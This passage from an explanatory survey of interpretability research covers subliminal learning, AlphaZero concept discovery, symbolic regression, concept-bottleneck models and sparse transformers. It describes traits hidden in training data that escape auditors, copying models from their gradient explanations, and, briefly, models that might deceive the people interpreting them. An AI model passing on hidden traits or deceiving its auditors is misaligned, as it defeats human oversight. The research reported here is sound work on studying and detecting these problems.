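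The effect isn't always easy to produce. *Subliminal Steering* (2026) found clear transfer from a prompted teacher in only one of four models, and none for a more complex belief such as "AI is superior to humans". But skills can transfer too. In *Beyond Owls* (2026), a teacher that had learned to count letters answered unrelated instructions, and a student trained on those answers became better at counting letters, though it stayed far below the teacher's 97.6% accuracy. A student from a different base model scored 9.5%, compared with 9.3% for a control.

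Researchers disagree about whether teacher and student must start from the same model. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) found no transfer of three animal preferences between OLMo and Qwen models in either direction. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026) varied the ingredients of pretraining separately and reports that teacher and student need not share initial weights, training data, size or architecture. Other researchers have found that traits can transfer between model families through ordinary text, which seems to work better than numbers. A shared starting model is probably not necessary, but it makes the effect much stronger, at least for numbers.

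Someone who reads the training data may therefore miss what a student will learn from it. Searching the number lists for cats would find nothing, although searching the training data was one way auditors confirmed hidden aims in earlier exercises. Specialised methods can detect such traits. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* identifies acquired traits from changes to the student's weights, and cites a method that recovers them from the training data by searching for a prompt that accounts for the data. A developer who trains a student on another model's outputs should probably also test it for unintended traits.

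### Rebuilding a model from its explanations

Explanations can also help someone copy the model they describe. Milli, Schmidt and colleagues (2018), in *Model Reconstruction from Model Explanations*, studied what happens if a company lets users query a private model and returns a gradient heat map with each answer. For a linear model, f(x) = w·x, the gradient is w, so a single explanation reveals every weight. Without explanations, copying a linear model with 784 input pixels would take 784 queries.

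Networks with one hidden layer take more work. Suppose that

f = 2 max(x₁, 0) + 3 max(x₂, 0)

The gradient is (2, 0) at the point (1, −1) and (2, 3) at (1, 1). The second hidden unit becomes active somewhere between these points, and the difference between the gradients, (0, 3), gives that unit's weights. Milli and colleagues' algorithm searches along a line for each such change, then uses a few more queries to work out the signs. If the hidden units' weights are linearly independent, it recovers a network with h hidden units in about h log h queries, regardless of the number of inputs. The number of queries needed to copy the network from its outputs alone grows with h times the number of inputs.

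For larger networks, the researchers trained a copy to match both the outputs and the gradients, which is distillation with explanations as extra targets. With gradients, the copy of a convolutional handwritten-digit network reached 95% accuracy after 10 queries, compared with 1,000 without them. The saving was only about tenfold for two larger image networks, and gradients helped very little when the copier used a ResNet-18 to imitate a VGG11, a different type of network. Returning SmoothGrad maps instead of plain gradients gave almost no protection against copying. *SoK* (2026), a survey of privacy attacks that use explanations, describes a later attack that needs no real data and uses gradient explanations in place of estimates from repeated queries.

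This risk is hard to separate from the benefit of explanations. In Pruthi and colleagues' teaching test, an explanation scores well if it helps a student predict the teacher's outputs, and that would also help someone trying to copy the teacher. But the risk depends on how many explanations a company provides and in what form. A lender that sends each rejected applicant one counterfactual reveals far less about its model than a service that returns gradients for any input, so Milli and colleagues' result is a weak reason to refuse an individual explanation.

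A language model's reasoning text can also help competitors copy the model, which is why some developers withhold it. As Wadhwa and colleagues point out, a student that sees only outputs has to work out how to do the task. Withholding the reasoning doesn't prevent copying, since a competitor can still train on the answers, and it removes information that users and auditors need. For example, the models in Young's tests mentioned the influence of a hint much more often in their reasoning than in their answers.

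## Can people learn something new from a trained network?

A student network can study its teacher's outputs on millions of examples, but a person has time for perhaps a few dozen. Researchers who want to teach people what a network has learned therefore need to find a small piece of its knowledge that people lack and can use. Chess is a convenient place to try this because programs have played it better than any human for decades, and centuries of books and recorded games show fairly clearly what human players already know.

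### Human concepts in AlphaZero

AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself and never saw a human game, so it might have represented positions in a way that no player would recognise. To find out, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022), in *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, trained linear probes to predict human chess concepts from its activations. They took many of the concepts from Stockfish 8, a conventional chess program with hand-written formulas for things like king safety. They also wrote 116 of their own, such as whether a player still has both bishops. They trained a separate probe for each concept at every layer and at many points during training.

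For many concepts, probes did badly on the raw board and on a network with random weights, so their success on the trained network came from something it had learned. Probe accuracy often stayed low for about the first 32,000 of a million training steps and then rose quickly. In the trained network, accuracy typically rose through the first ten or so of the 20 layers and then levelled off. McGrath and colleagues also report in their 2021 preprint that the network's estimate of who was winning depended at first mainly on which pieces each side had. King safety and mobility (how freely the pieces can move) became important much later.

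The mismatches matter more to someone hoping to learn from AlphaZero. As the program grew stronger, its activations matched Stockfish's measure of threats more closely at first and less closely later. The probe for Stockfish's overall score also made some very large errors. In 12 of the most extreme, it rated White's position much higher than Stockfish did, and in all 12 White could capture Black's queen. The network had probably already taken the capture into account. AlphaZero's knowledge therefore only partly overlaps with human knowledge. Like other probing results, these don't show which concepts AlphaZero uses to choose its moves.

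### Searching for unfamiliar concepts

Because a probe can only test for a concept that someone has already defined, Schut and colleagues searched for new ones by starting from AlphaZero's preferences. They first posted the study in 2023 and published a revised version in a journal as *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (2025).

Before it moves, AlphaZero explores many possible continuations and settles on the one it rates highest. If it clearly prefers one line of play to another, there may be a concept that the chosen line has more of. Schut and colleagues look for a vector v that solves

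minimise ‖v‖₁ subject to v·zₜ⁺ ≥ v·zₜ⁻ for every t ≤ T

Here zₜ⁺ lists the activations at one layer after t moves of the chosen line, zₜ⁻ lists them for a rejected line, and T is the length of the line. The norm ‖v‖₁ is the sum of the sizes of v's entries, so the search favours vectors that use few activations.

Suppose a layer has three activations. After one move, they are (3, 1, 2) in the chosen line and (1, 1, 2) in the rejected one. After two moves, they are (4, 1, 2) and (2, 2, 2). The vector (1, 0, 0) scores the chosen line higher both times, by 3 to 1 and by 4 to 2. The vector (1, −1, 0) also works, but it uses two activations where one is enough. (A vector of zeros would satisfy the inequality too, so in practice the search has to demand a definite gap.)

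When a plan works by preventing something, such as the loss of a piece, the researchers reverse the inequality. They also compare the chosen line with several rejected ones that branch off at different moves, which makes a vector less likely to mix unrelated ideas.

To find positions that call for advanced knowledge, they took two versions of AlphaZero that differed by 75 Elo points and kept positions where the two chose different moves. With that gap, the stronger version should score about 61% against the weaker one. They searched two late layers in which AlphaZero's games produced more varied activations than grandmasters' games did. At layer 19, for example, activations from AlphaZero's games spanned 8,269 independent directions, compared with 7,857 for grandmasters' games.

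### Filtering the candidates

Some, perhaps many, of the resulting vectors represented something familiar or applied to only one position. Schut and colleagues therefore tested whether another network could learn each concept. For each vector, they collected positions in which it separated AlphaZero's chosen line from a rejected one. The student was the most recent earlier version of AlphaZero whose top move matched the final version's in fewer than 20% of these positions. They trained the student to match the final version's move probabilities on some of the positions, then tested it on the rest.

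Students learned a concept faster from positions selected for it than from random positions in AlphaZero's games. In the published examples, 50 passes through a small set of positions improved a student as much as 10,000 to 250,000 steps of ordinary self-play. Students that trained on a concept's positions also improved more on random positions than students that trained on random ones. They may therefore have learned more about chess in general from the selected positions, as well as the concept itself.

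This stage removed 97.6% of the candidate concepts. The journal version attributes this figure to the rule for choosing a student. A concept could be removed before any teaching took place because no suitable student existed, so the figure doesn't mean that 97.6% of AlphaZero's concepts can't be taught.

The remaining concepts had to pass a test of novelty. The researchers tried to rebuild each vector from the main directions in the activations for AlphaZero's games, and then from the same number of directions for human games:

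novelty = (error using human games) − (error using AlphaZero's games)

They kept a concept only if this was positive for every number of directions they tried, which removed another 27.1%. Out of 1,000 candidates, about 17 would survive both stages. The test compares a concept with what people have played, so an idea that grandmasters know but rarely get to use could pass as new.

### Teaching four grandmasters

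The four grandmasters who took part were all current or former world champions. Each worked on three or four concepts, with about four puzzles per concept, in three phases:

1. The grandmaster tried to find the best move in each puzzle.
2. The researchers showed the same puzzles again with AlphaZero's continuations, but no verbal explanation.
3. The grandmaster tried new puzzles for the same concepts.

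| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 (0%) | 5 of 12 (42%) |
| 2 | 4 of 12 (33%) | 7 of 12 (58%) |
| 3 | 3 of 12 (25%) | 5 of 12 (42%) |
| 4 | 6 of 16 (38%) | 7 of 15 (47%) |

The 2023 version gives the last score as 44%, which would be 7 of 16, and the journal version still lists a gain of 6 percentage points. Both versions report 36 to 48 puzzles per player, but this seems to count the first set twice because phase 2 repeats it. Each player attempted 24 to 31 different puzzles.

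In one of the puzzles, the grandmaster put a bishop on e3, a natural square. AlphaZero first moved the bishop to g5, where it provoked Black into advancing a pawn to h6, and only then retreated to e3. This apparently pointless detour helps White because the pawn's advance weakens the protection around Black's king. A few moves later, White can give up the queen for a knight and a bishop and have the better position. Without the pawn on h6, the same sacrifice would lose. The grandmaster who studied this concept solved none of its four puzzles before the teaching and two of four afterwards.

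All four players improved, and their combined score rose from 25% to 47%. Scores rose on 8 of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on 3 and fell on 2. Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a standard error of 0.12. That standard error looks too small, since this average and this mix of rises, ties and falls would give at least 0.3. The average gain could still be more than twice the corrected standard error, so luck probably doesn't explain all of it.

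The cause of the improvement is harder to identify. The players solved different puzzles before and after the teaching, and although the researchers divided the puzzles at random, two easier ones out of 12 would raise a score by 17 percentage points. The study also had no comparison group of players who saw AlphaZero's solutions to unrelated positions. Schut and colleagues acknowledge that the teaching may simply have prompted the players to look for strange moves, which such a group would have helped to test. They think this less likely with world champions, who routinely look for unobvious ideas. They did make this comparison with student networks, and there the concept's positions improved play in general.

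The study also counted a move as correct if AlphaZero chose it, and didn't test whether the players won more games. AlphaZero is much stronger than any human, so copying its moves should usually help, but a grandmaster who doesn't understand the follow-up could easily end up in a worse position. The results are good evidence that experts can learn something from a few dozen of AlphaZero's positions, but weaker evidence that the players acquired the particular concepts in the vectors, which even the researchers found hard to describe in words.

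### What happens without familiar openings

People may learn less from a network's concept than its name suggests if the concept is tied to the kinds of position in the training data. Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025) examined this in *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, using a 270-million-parameter transformer rather than AlphaZero. The transformer plays standard chess at grandmaster level without searching ahead, but is far weaker at Chess960, a variant that shuffles the pieces on the back row, making memorised openings useless.

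The researchers trained probes for six human concepts, such as control of the centre, on standard positions and then tested them on 240 Chess960 positions that experts had labelled. They used three types of probe for each concept, and accuracy fell in all 18 comparisons. It fell by 1.5 to 11.7 percentage points, with an average of 7.6, which is less than the 10–20% reported in the paper's summary. For knight outposts (squares where a knight is hard to drive away), the best probe's accuracy fell from 83.6% to 72.4%.

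Lomasov and colleagues conclude that the network relies more on memorised patterns than on abstract concepts. This fits its poor play in Chess960, but the result could partly reflect the probes, which were not trained on shuffled positions. The network might represent an outpost along slightly different directions in the two games. Probes trained only on Chess960 also did worse than those for standard chess, though they had few training positions.

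Accuracy also fell with depth, from about 70–85% in the early layers to 50–65% by layer 15 of 18. The researchers describe the later layers as increasingly alien. Another possibility is that these layers keep only what the network needs to choose a move. In either case, a concept that a probe finds in one layer may be missing from the layers that determine the move. Schut and colleagues took all their positions from standard chess, so it is unknown whether their grandmasters would recognise the new ideas in Chess960.

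### Reading an equation out of a network

Scientists would like to learn about nature from a network, not only about games. One approach is symbolic regression, a search for a short formula that fits a set of numbers. The search is slow because the number of possible formulas grows exponentially with their length. With 10 symbols, there are 10¹² strings of length 12. Gradient descent can't help because the choice between symbols, such as a plus or minus sign, is discrete.

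Lemos, Jeffrey and colleagues (2022), in *Rediscovering orbital mechanics with machine learning*, made the search easier by training a network first. They used NASA's records of the positions and velocities of 31 bodies in the solar system, at half-hour intervals over 30 years. Their network treated every pair of bodies as connected, and one part of it computed an interaction e for each pair. The predicted acceleration of body i was

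aᵢ = (sum of the interactions on i) / vᵢ

where vᵢ was a number that the network had to learn for each body. Nobody told the network how heavy the planets were, but because of where vᵢ stands in the formula, it plays the part of mass.

The researchers then removed the part that computed e, ran it on 500 pairs of bodies and searched for a formula that gave the same outputs. Their software ranked candidates by how much each extra bit of complexity reduced the error. Suppose that a formula with 5 symbols has an error of 0.40, one with 7 has 0.05 and one with 11 has 0.04. The second formula reduces the error by 0.175 per added symbol and the third by only 0.0025, so the software would prefer the second. The best candidate for the planets was Newton's law of gravitation:

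F = G m₁m₂ / r²

Here m₁ and m₂ are the masses, r is the distance between the bodies and G is a constant. When the researchers re-estimated the masses with this formula, the estimates were almost exactly right.

The formula predicted the orbits much better than the network it came from. Lemos and colleagues welcomed this because they wanted to learn about the planets. It would be a defect in a surrogate model, which is meant to reproduce the network's predictions, including its mistakes.

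However, the researchers had built large parts of Newton's theory into the network's structure: forces act between pairs of bodies, each force has an equal and opposite one, and acceleration is force divided by mass. The network still had to learn how force depends on mass and distance, but the researchers could recognize the right answer because they already knew it.

An earlier version of the method had already produced a previously unknown formula, which predicts the concentration of dark matter from the mass of nearby cosmic structures, according to the review *Interpretable Machine Learning in Physics* (2025). In *NestyNet. III. Symbolic Regression from Analytic Neural Surrogates* (2026), researchers exactly recovered all 120 equations in a standard physics benchmark from noise-free data. The search for formulas is therefore improving quickly. But the benchmark's equations were already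 known, and the dark-matter formula came from a detailed simulation, so astronomers would still have to check it against observations.

### From the network to the world

Oh and Jin (2026), in *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models*, argue that an accurate network and a faithful explanation of it are not enough to support a conclusion about nature. Researchers check reliability by comparing the network's predictions with what happens in the world, and faithfulness by comparing the explanation with the network. Neither check compares how the network reaches its answers with how the world produces the outcomes.

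Oh and Jin start with networks that DeGrave and others had trained to detect COVID-19 from chest X-rays. The networks did well on held-out images, and heat maps showed that they relied partly on the markers that label the left or right side of the body. Swapping a marker between a positive and a negative image confirmed this, changing the output far more than swapping a random patch of the same size. But the markers have nothing to do with the disease. Positive and negative images came from different sources, and at new hospitals the networks lost about half their performance. The heat maps did not distinguish a marker from a patch of diseased lung, so researchers needed to know something about X-rays and lungs to tell them apart.

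Testing at new hospitals exposed this fault, but it can't expose every fault of this kind. Suppose that sick patients everywhere lie differently on the X-ray table from healthy ones. A network that relies on posture would then give the same diagnoses at every hospital as one that relies on the lungs. To tell the two apart, researchers would have to suspect posture, then test the networks on a sick patient lying the way healthy patients do, or on a ward where everyone lies the same way.

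Finally, Oh and Jin imagine a network that is never wrong and uses no accidental clues. It might still compute its answers by steps that differ from nature's, because many mechanisms can produce the same outputs. A perfectly faithful explanation of the network would then misdescribe nature. Even if the steps did match, a scientist with only these two checks could not tell.

One reply is to build the right structure into the network, as Lemos and colleagues did. Oh and Jin accept that an explanation of such a network can describe the world, but say that the structure comes from the scientist's assumptions. Where those assumptions don't constrain the network, it can still differ from nature.

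Newton's law illustrates both points. The researchers supplied the division into forces and masses, and the dependence on distance came from the data. The law predicts the planets' motion extremely well, but general relativity explains the same orbits through the curvature of spacetime instead of a force. A formula can therefore be accurate, simple and useful even if a later theory explains the mechanism differently.

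The argument applies less to the chess study. The rules of chess are known, so there is no hidden mechanism for a network to get wrong, and players can test an idea in games. A grandmaster doesn't need to know whether AlphaZero chose a move for the same reason they did. The argument does apply to the claim that a grandmaster who finds the move has learned AlphaZero's concept, because two players can find the same move in different ways.

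Oh and Jin's conclusion depends on what counts as a test of reliability. They treat an experiment on the world as outside evidence, even if its purpose is to test the network. A biologist who can change one gene while keeping the others fixed could include such experiments among the network's tests, which would expose many accidental clues. The imagined perfect network would remain a problem, but it is an equally serious problem for theories that people devise, because fitting every observation so far does not prove a theory. The argument is a strong objection to publishing a heat map as a discovery, but it is not a reason to stop using networks in research.

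An accurate network and a faithful explanation can still suggest how the world might work, which gives scientists something to investigate. Oh and Jin insist that even this needs outside support, such as a fit with existing theory or a possible experiment, because otherwise a marker on an X-ray would be as good a hypothesis as a shadow on the lung. The dark-matter formula meets this requirement because astronomers can compare it with observations.

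### Language models as teachers

AlphaZero could not answer the grandmasters' questions. In *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability*, Kim, Hewitt and colleagues (2025) propose using language models' ability to converse. They call their approach agentic interpretability: the model takes the initiative in helping a user understand it. Over many turns, it keeps track of what the user knows and has misunderstood, and adjusts its explanations to fit. The user should gradually get better at predicting the model.

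In their hypothetical chess example, a language model with AlphaZero's skill might notice that a player understands sacrifices but struggles with slow manoeuvres. It could then coin a name for one of its concepts, set puzzles slightly beyond the player's ability and answer questions about them. The players in the 2025 study could not ask why their own move was worse, and Schut and colleagues suggest letting future participants play out their alternatives against AlphaZero.

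Kim and colleagues accept that the approach depends on a cooperative model, and recommend examining a model's internals directly when it might be deceptive. They also suggest questioning a model while changing its activations, because a deceptive model would then have to keep its answers consistent with the effects of those changes. Even honest models often can't explain their own behavior, but Kim and colleagues hope that a user and the model can work out the reasons together.

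Testing whether such teaching works would be difficult. Unlike a heat map, which is the same for everyone, a conversation depends on the user's replies, so no two users receive the same explanation. A small change in wording can also change the model's replies considerably. Researchers therefore can't easily repeat an experiment or find out which part of a conversation helped.

Kim and colleagues suggest measuring the result instead. Let c(x) record whether a concept applies to a case x. After the conversation, the user predicts c(x) for new cases, and researchers count how often the prediction is right. This works for a question such as whether the model would refuse a request, because researchers can run the model to check. When nobody can compute c(x), they would have to rely on a practical outcome, such as whether a chess player's rating rises, but that rise could come from ordinary practice.

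Kim and colleagues propose using language models in place of users during development to save time and money. An explanation that helps a model may not help a person, which is also the risk of using student networks to judge heat maps. The final test would have to involve people, including a comparison group that studies the same positions and solutions for the same amount of time without a tutor. The grandmaster study had no comparison group, and the 2025 proposal reports no experiment.

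## Is it better to build networks that are interpretable from the start?

Most of the methods described so far are used to work out what a trained network does. In 2019, the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued that developers should stop doing this for high-stakes decisions and instead use models that people can understand. Her case is strongest for data in tables. More recently, researchers have built language models with parts that people can understand, which test whether the idea works on a larger scale.

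### Rudin's argument

Rudin mainly criticizes surrogate models, such as a decision tree extracted from a network. If the tree always agrees with the network, it could replace the network. If the two sometimes disagree, the tree is wrong about the network in those cases. Craven and Shavlik's heart-disease trees, for example, disagreed with their network on about 6% of patients, so for those patients the tree explained a decision that the network had not made. A doctor could find these patients by running both models, but even for the rest, agreement doesn't show that the tree and the network reached the decision in the same way.

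This would matter less if readable models were much less accurate, because hospitals and courts might then need the network anyway. Rudin argues that for many problems where the data has meaningful columns, such as age or blood pressure, a readable model is just as accurate. In one of her examples, a short list of rules about age, sex and past offences predicted re-arrest about as well as COMPAS, a proprietary system that US courts use. In *Ante-Hoc Methods for Interpretable Deep Models*, Di Marino, Bevilacqua and colleagues follow Rudin in calling the trade-off between accuracy and interpretability a myth. They add that companies have reasons to avoid readable models, which take more work to develop and may reveal trade secrets.

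Results from earlier sections support Rudin's claim for some tabular datasets but not all. *NeuroRule*'s short rule sets were slightly more accurate than the network on heart disease. On printed letters, which also come as a table of measurements, Suh and Jha's best logic network was more than 20 percentage points less accurate than its teacher. A measurement of a letter's shape probably means less on its own than a blood test result does.

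### The pneumonia model

An additive model computes a separate contribution for each feature and adds them up:

f(x) = b + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + fₙ(xₙ)

Each fᵢ can be a curve of any shape, so the model is more flexible than a linear one, but a reader can still plot every curve. In a neural additive model, a small network computes each curve. The journey model used earlier to compare attribution methods isn't additive, because it adds 6 minutes only when there is both traffic and rain. An extra term for that pair, f₁₂(x₁, x₂), can capture those minutes, and a reader can view the term as a heat map. But 50 features form 1,225 possible pairs, so developers have to keep only a few.

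In 2015, Rich Caruana and colleagues published the pneumonia model that predicted a lower risk for patients with asthma. It was an additive model with some pairwise terms, so a doctor could see the effect of asthma by looking at a single term, and the developers could change that term without retraining the model.

Di Marino and colleagues miss the point of the pneumonia example when they describe the model as a black box. Neural networks trained on the same problem in the 1990s were more accurate than the alternatives at the time, but researchers decided against using them after a separate method, which learned readable rules, found the asthma pattern. The networks had probably learned it too, and nobody could tell what other dangerous patterns they contained.

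A doctor had to recognise that the additive model's asthma term, though accurate under current care, was dangerous for deciding who needs treatment. Deleting the term may not be enough, because another feature, such as wheezing, could carry some of the same information.

### Replies to Rudin

Rudin's dilemma applies only to explanations meant to reproduce the whole network, and many useful ones aren't. A counterfactual can be exactly right about one rejected applicant while leaving out nearly everything else about the network, so it neither replaces the network nor misdescribes it. But partial explanations only answer the questions that someone thinks to ask, whereas a doctor reading through the terms of the pneumonia model could find the asthma problem without already suspecting it.

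People can also misinterpret a readable model, such as Lipton's flu model. In the apartment-price experiments, seeing a model's weights made people worse at noticing its large mistakes.

The most practical reply to Rudin's argument is that people already use many networks for tasks that no readable model can do nearly as well. Someone who has to decide whether a language model is safe can't wait for a readable replacement. The argument is therefore a good reason to try a readable model first for tabular data, but it helps little with the networks that are hardest to understand.

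### Prototypes and concept bottlenecks

An additive model of an image's pixels would explain very little, because a single pixel has no meaning of its own. Designers of interpretable image networks usually use an ordinary network to extract more meaningful features, then make only the later steps interpretable.

Ji, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *A Comprehensive Survey on Self-Interpretable Neural Networks*, point out that building an explanation into a network doesn't guarantee that the explanation means anything. For example, some networks compute their own coefficients for each input:

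f(x) = α₁(x)x₁ + α₂(x)x₂ + … + αₙ(x)xₙ + b

Writing a network as f(x) = α(x)·x + b, like a linear model whose coefficients depend on the input, explains nothing by itself. With a single feature and b = 0, any function can be written this way (except at x = 0) by setting α(x) = f(x)/x. One remedy is to train the network so that its coefficients stay close to its gradient, which lets them predict how the output responds to small changes in the input.

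A prototype network stores representative cases learned in training, such as patches from photographs of birds, and scores a new image by its similarity to them. It can display the matching patches side by side as an explanation of its answer. This shows that the network matched one wing to another, but not whether the match was based on colour, shape or background.

A concept bottleneck model predicts human concepts first and uses only those to predict the answer:

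x → c = φ(x) → y = ψ(c)

Here φ is a network that turns the input x into concept scores c, and ψ is usually a linear model. Suppose the score for one species of bird is 3 × (yellow belly) − 2 × (black crown), and the network gives a photograph 0.9 for the belly and 0.2 for the crown. The species scores 2.7 − 0.4 = 2.3. A birdwatcher who sees that the crown is black can change 0.2 to 1, which lowers the score to 0.7. A heat map doesn't allow this kind of correction.

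Training a concept bottleneck normally requires a label for every concept in every image, which is expensive. The concept scores can also carry information about things other than the concepts they are named after, a problem called leakage. A network might give 0.90 for "yellow belly" when the background is water and 0.91 when it is forest, and a flexible ψ could use the difference.

Parchami-Araghi, Rao and colleagues (2025) argue in *FaCT* that prototype networks and concept bottlenecks often give unfaithful explanations, partly because the network that extracts the concepts is still uninterpretable. Their image classifier contains a sparse autoencoder and passes only the autoencoder's reconstruction to the later layers, so every prediction is computed from its concepts. The other layers are designed to act as multiplication by a matrix for any given image, so the concepts' contributions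 add up exactly to the logit, and the pixels' contributions add up exactly to each concept's activation. In one image of a school bus, the concept "yellow" supplied 4.3% of the logit.

However, the matrix changes from image to image, so removing "yellow" would also change how the later layers treat the other concepts, and the logit wouldn't necessarily fall by 4.3%. Contributions that add up exactly are useful, but Integrated Gradients also produces them, and they don't show what would happen if the input were different.

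### Adding a bottleneck to a frozen network

It takes less work to keep a trained network and replace only its last step. In a post-hoc concept bottleneck, the frozen network f produces activations, a small added layer π turns them into concept scores, and a new classifier h uses those scores to make the prediction, h(π(f(x))). Developers can avoid labelling every image by hand by training π either on a separate collection of labelled images or on labels from a model that connects pictures with text.

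*On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models* (Schmalwasser, Blunk and colleagues, 2026) shows that it is a mistake to judge the result by its accuracy, as developers often do, because random concepts can be competitive with real ones. Suppose the frozen network has two activations, a₁ and a₂, and its original logit for a species was 2a₁. Someone defines c₁ = a₁ + a₂ and calls it "yellow belly", then defines c₂ = a₁ − a₂ and calls it "black crown". The new classifier can add the two scores to get 2a₁, so it is exactly as accurate as the original, although the names are meaningless.

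The same thing can happen in large networks. If the activations a vary in only m independent directions, they can be written as a = Uz, where z has m entries. With m or more random concepts, c = Pa, the classifier can recover the activations as

a = U(PU)⁺c

where ⁺ marks a generalised inverse. Researchers think that activations often lie close to a surface with far fewer dimensions than the network has activations, so a fairly modest number of random concepts may be enough.

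Schmalwasser and colleagues then identify two causes of wrong concepts when developers do try to learn real ones. The first is a difference between the images a layer learns concepts from and the images it is applied to. A layer that learned "yellow" from photographs of cars may not recognise it on birds. They suggest training a classifier to tell the two sets of images apart, and expecting more errors in the concepts if it can do so easily. The second cause is consistent mistakes in automatic labels. Random mistakes tend to cancel out, but if the labelling model always reports "sky" and "clouds" together, the added layer can't learn to separate them. Tests on photographs and on artificial images with known concepts confirmed that measures based on these two causes could reveal failures that accuracy didn't show.

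Schmalwasser and colleagues call a concept faithful if its score matches what its name describes. This differs from faithfulness to the model. The new classifier does use the score called "yellow belly", but that score may measure something other than a yellow belly. If the original network stays in use, the bottleneck becomes a surrogate and Rudin's objection applies to it again.

### Steerling-8B

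The company Guide Labs ran the largest test of a concept bottleneck in a language model. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) describes the model, Steerling-8B, which has 8 billion parameters. Julius Adebayo, who also led the tests of heat maps described earlier, supervised the project. Steerling-8B learned to fill in masked tokens and generates text in blocks of 64 tokens, while most language models write one token at a time from left to right.

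To build a list of concepts, the developers used a language model to tag 44 million short passages and software to group the tags into 33,732 concepts covering topics, tone and other properties. A smaller model then labelled the whole training text. Steerling-8B learned to predict these known concepts, along with about three times as many unknown concepts that had no labels.

The concept module sits between the transformer and the final layer. It splits the transformer's activations h into three parts:

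h = k + u + ε

Here k is the sum of the known concepts' directions, each multiplied by a strength between 0 and 1, u is the same for the unknown concepts, and ε is whatever remains. The final layer is linear, so the logit for a token y splits in the same way:

logit(y) = k·W_y + u·W_y + ε·W_y

If a concept's direction would add 2.5 to a token's logit at full strength, it adds exactly 2 when the concept has a strength of 0.8. In the finished model, at most 32 known and 128 unknown concepts contribute at each position.

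The three parts add up to h exactly because ε is defined as the remainder, so they would do so for any choice of concepts, including random ones. The corrections in Ameisen and colleagues' local replacement models guaranteed a match in the same way. Whether the split is informative depends on training, which pushed ε towards zero and sometimes removed it so that the model couldn't rely on it. The developers considered removing ε permanently, but the loss of capability was too large.

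The concept module accounts for about 4% of the parameters. For a fixed list of concepts, the module grows in proportion to the width of the network, while the rest of the network grows with the square of the width. The module's share therefore falls from about 89% in a model with 10 million parameters to below 1% in the largest models, although a longer list of concepts would raise it.

To measure the module's effect on performance, Madsen and colleagues trained smaller models with and without it, across three orders of magnitude of compute. They describe the penalty as a small, fixed offset in the exponents of their scaling laws that doesn't grow with scale. For ordinary left-to-right models, ten times as much compute reduced the loss by about 13% without the module and 15% with it. If those trends continued, the interpretable models would eventually overtake the others. The researchers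 offer a more likely explanation for the difference, which is that the long list of concepts holds back the smallest models and makes later progress look faster. The results are good evidence against a penalty that grows within this range, but measuring it precisely for a model of 8 billion parameters would require training the same model without the module.

Madsen and colleagues instead compared Steerling-8B with other developers' models of similar size, which used 2 to 16 times as much compute. The table gives average percentage scores across seven benchmarks for the base models and six for the versions trained to follow instructions.

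| Model | Base model | Instruction-following version |
|---|---|---|
| Steerling-8B | 51.6 | 33.6 |
| Llama 2 7B | 48.2 | 27.9 |
| DeepSeek 7B | 49.3 | 37.4 |
| Gemma 1 7B | 60.4 | – |
| LLaDA 8B | 61.8 | 54.7 |
| Llama 3 8B | 60.0 | 55.4 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 67.3 | 51.7 |

As the developers say, the base model is within about 10% of the other models' average, but the gap is about 26% for the instruction-following versions, which are closer to what people use. Some of the difference surely comes from the smaller training budget, but the comparison doesn't show how much is due to the budget and how much to the module. All of these models are far weaker than the leading models of 2026.

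### How interpretable is Steerling-8B?

Guide Labs measured the model's interpretability with four scores: how well the model predicts the concept labels, how much the known and unknown concepts overlap, how much of each logit comes from concepts, and whether the words a concept promotes match its name. A language model judged the last of these and gave the base model an average of 3.77 out of 5.

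Known and unknown concepts together supplied 87.6% of the base model's logits by size. A model that made every prediction with unknown concepts, which nobody had named in advance, would still score 100% on this measure. The overlap between known and unknown concepts also nearly doubled when the developers trained the model to follow instructions.

People evaluated only the concept list. Nine annotators saw the words most closely associated with each of 100 concepts, and in 55% of their responses they said that the words formed a recognisable concept. In a second test on 34 concepts, annotators gave the automatic names an average rating of 3.98 out of 5, compared with 3.50 for names that other people had written. Many of the concepts therefore make sense to people, but the study didn't test whether they help anyone predict the model's behaviour or correct it.

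Steering tests more directly what the concepts do. After the main training run, about a third of the less common concepts never became active when the researchers added the concepts' directions to the model's activations. The model had never encountered such changes in training, and steering improved after the researchers added short periods of training that included them. A concept can therefore contribute an exact amount to the output without giving users reliable control over the output.

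The design does make it easier to choose a baseline for feature attribution. Masked tokens appeared throughout Steerling-8B's training, so a mask is a natural way to represent a missing word. Madsen and colleagues use the mask as the baseline for Integrated Gradients and say that the model was trained on the states along the path from the baseline to the input. That seems true only of the two ends, since the points between them are mixtures of a mask and a word. Masking a word and running the model again avoids this problem.

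Madsen and colleagues don't claim that the whole model is readable. The module shows which concepts contributed to a token, but an ordinary transformer determines which concepts are active. If the model wrongly detects the concept "medical advice", an engineer would still need post-hoc methods to find out why.

### Transformers with few connections

OpenAI researchers Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) tried to make the transformer itself readable in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*. They trained small language models on Python code and set all but the largest weights to zero after every training step. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero. Each neuron then has only a few connections, which makes the network less likely to spread a concept over many neurons.

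The researchers wrote 20 simple tasks, such as closing a string with the right kind of quotation mark. For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit that could do it with every other part of the model fixed at its average activation. The circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models that predicted code equally well. Disabling a circuit while leaving the rest of the model intact severely harmed performance on its task.

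The circuit for quotation marks has 12 nodes and 9 connections. One neuron responds to any opening quotation mark, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. A later attention head uses the first neuron's signal to find the opening mark. It copies the second neuron's signal to the end of the string, where that signal determines which mark comes next.

Another circuit determines whether the model closes a list with one bracket or two. It averages an "open bracket" signal over all the preceding tokens and compares the result with a threshold. Two open brackets among 10 tokens give an average of 0.2, but among 40 tokens only 0.05. The researchers therefore predicted that the model would close a long nested list with only one bracket, and it did, even with all its other parts working. Ordinary models of similar ability made the same mistake. This is unusually good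 evidence for a circuit, because the explanation predicted an error that nobody had used to find it.

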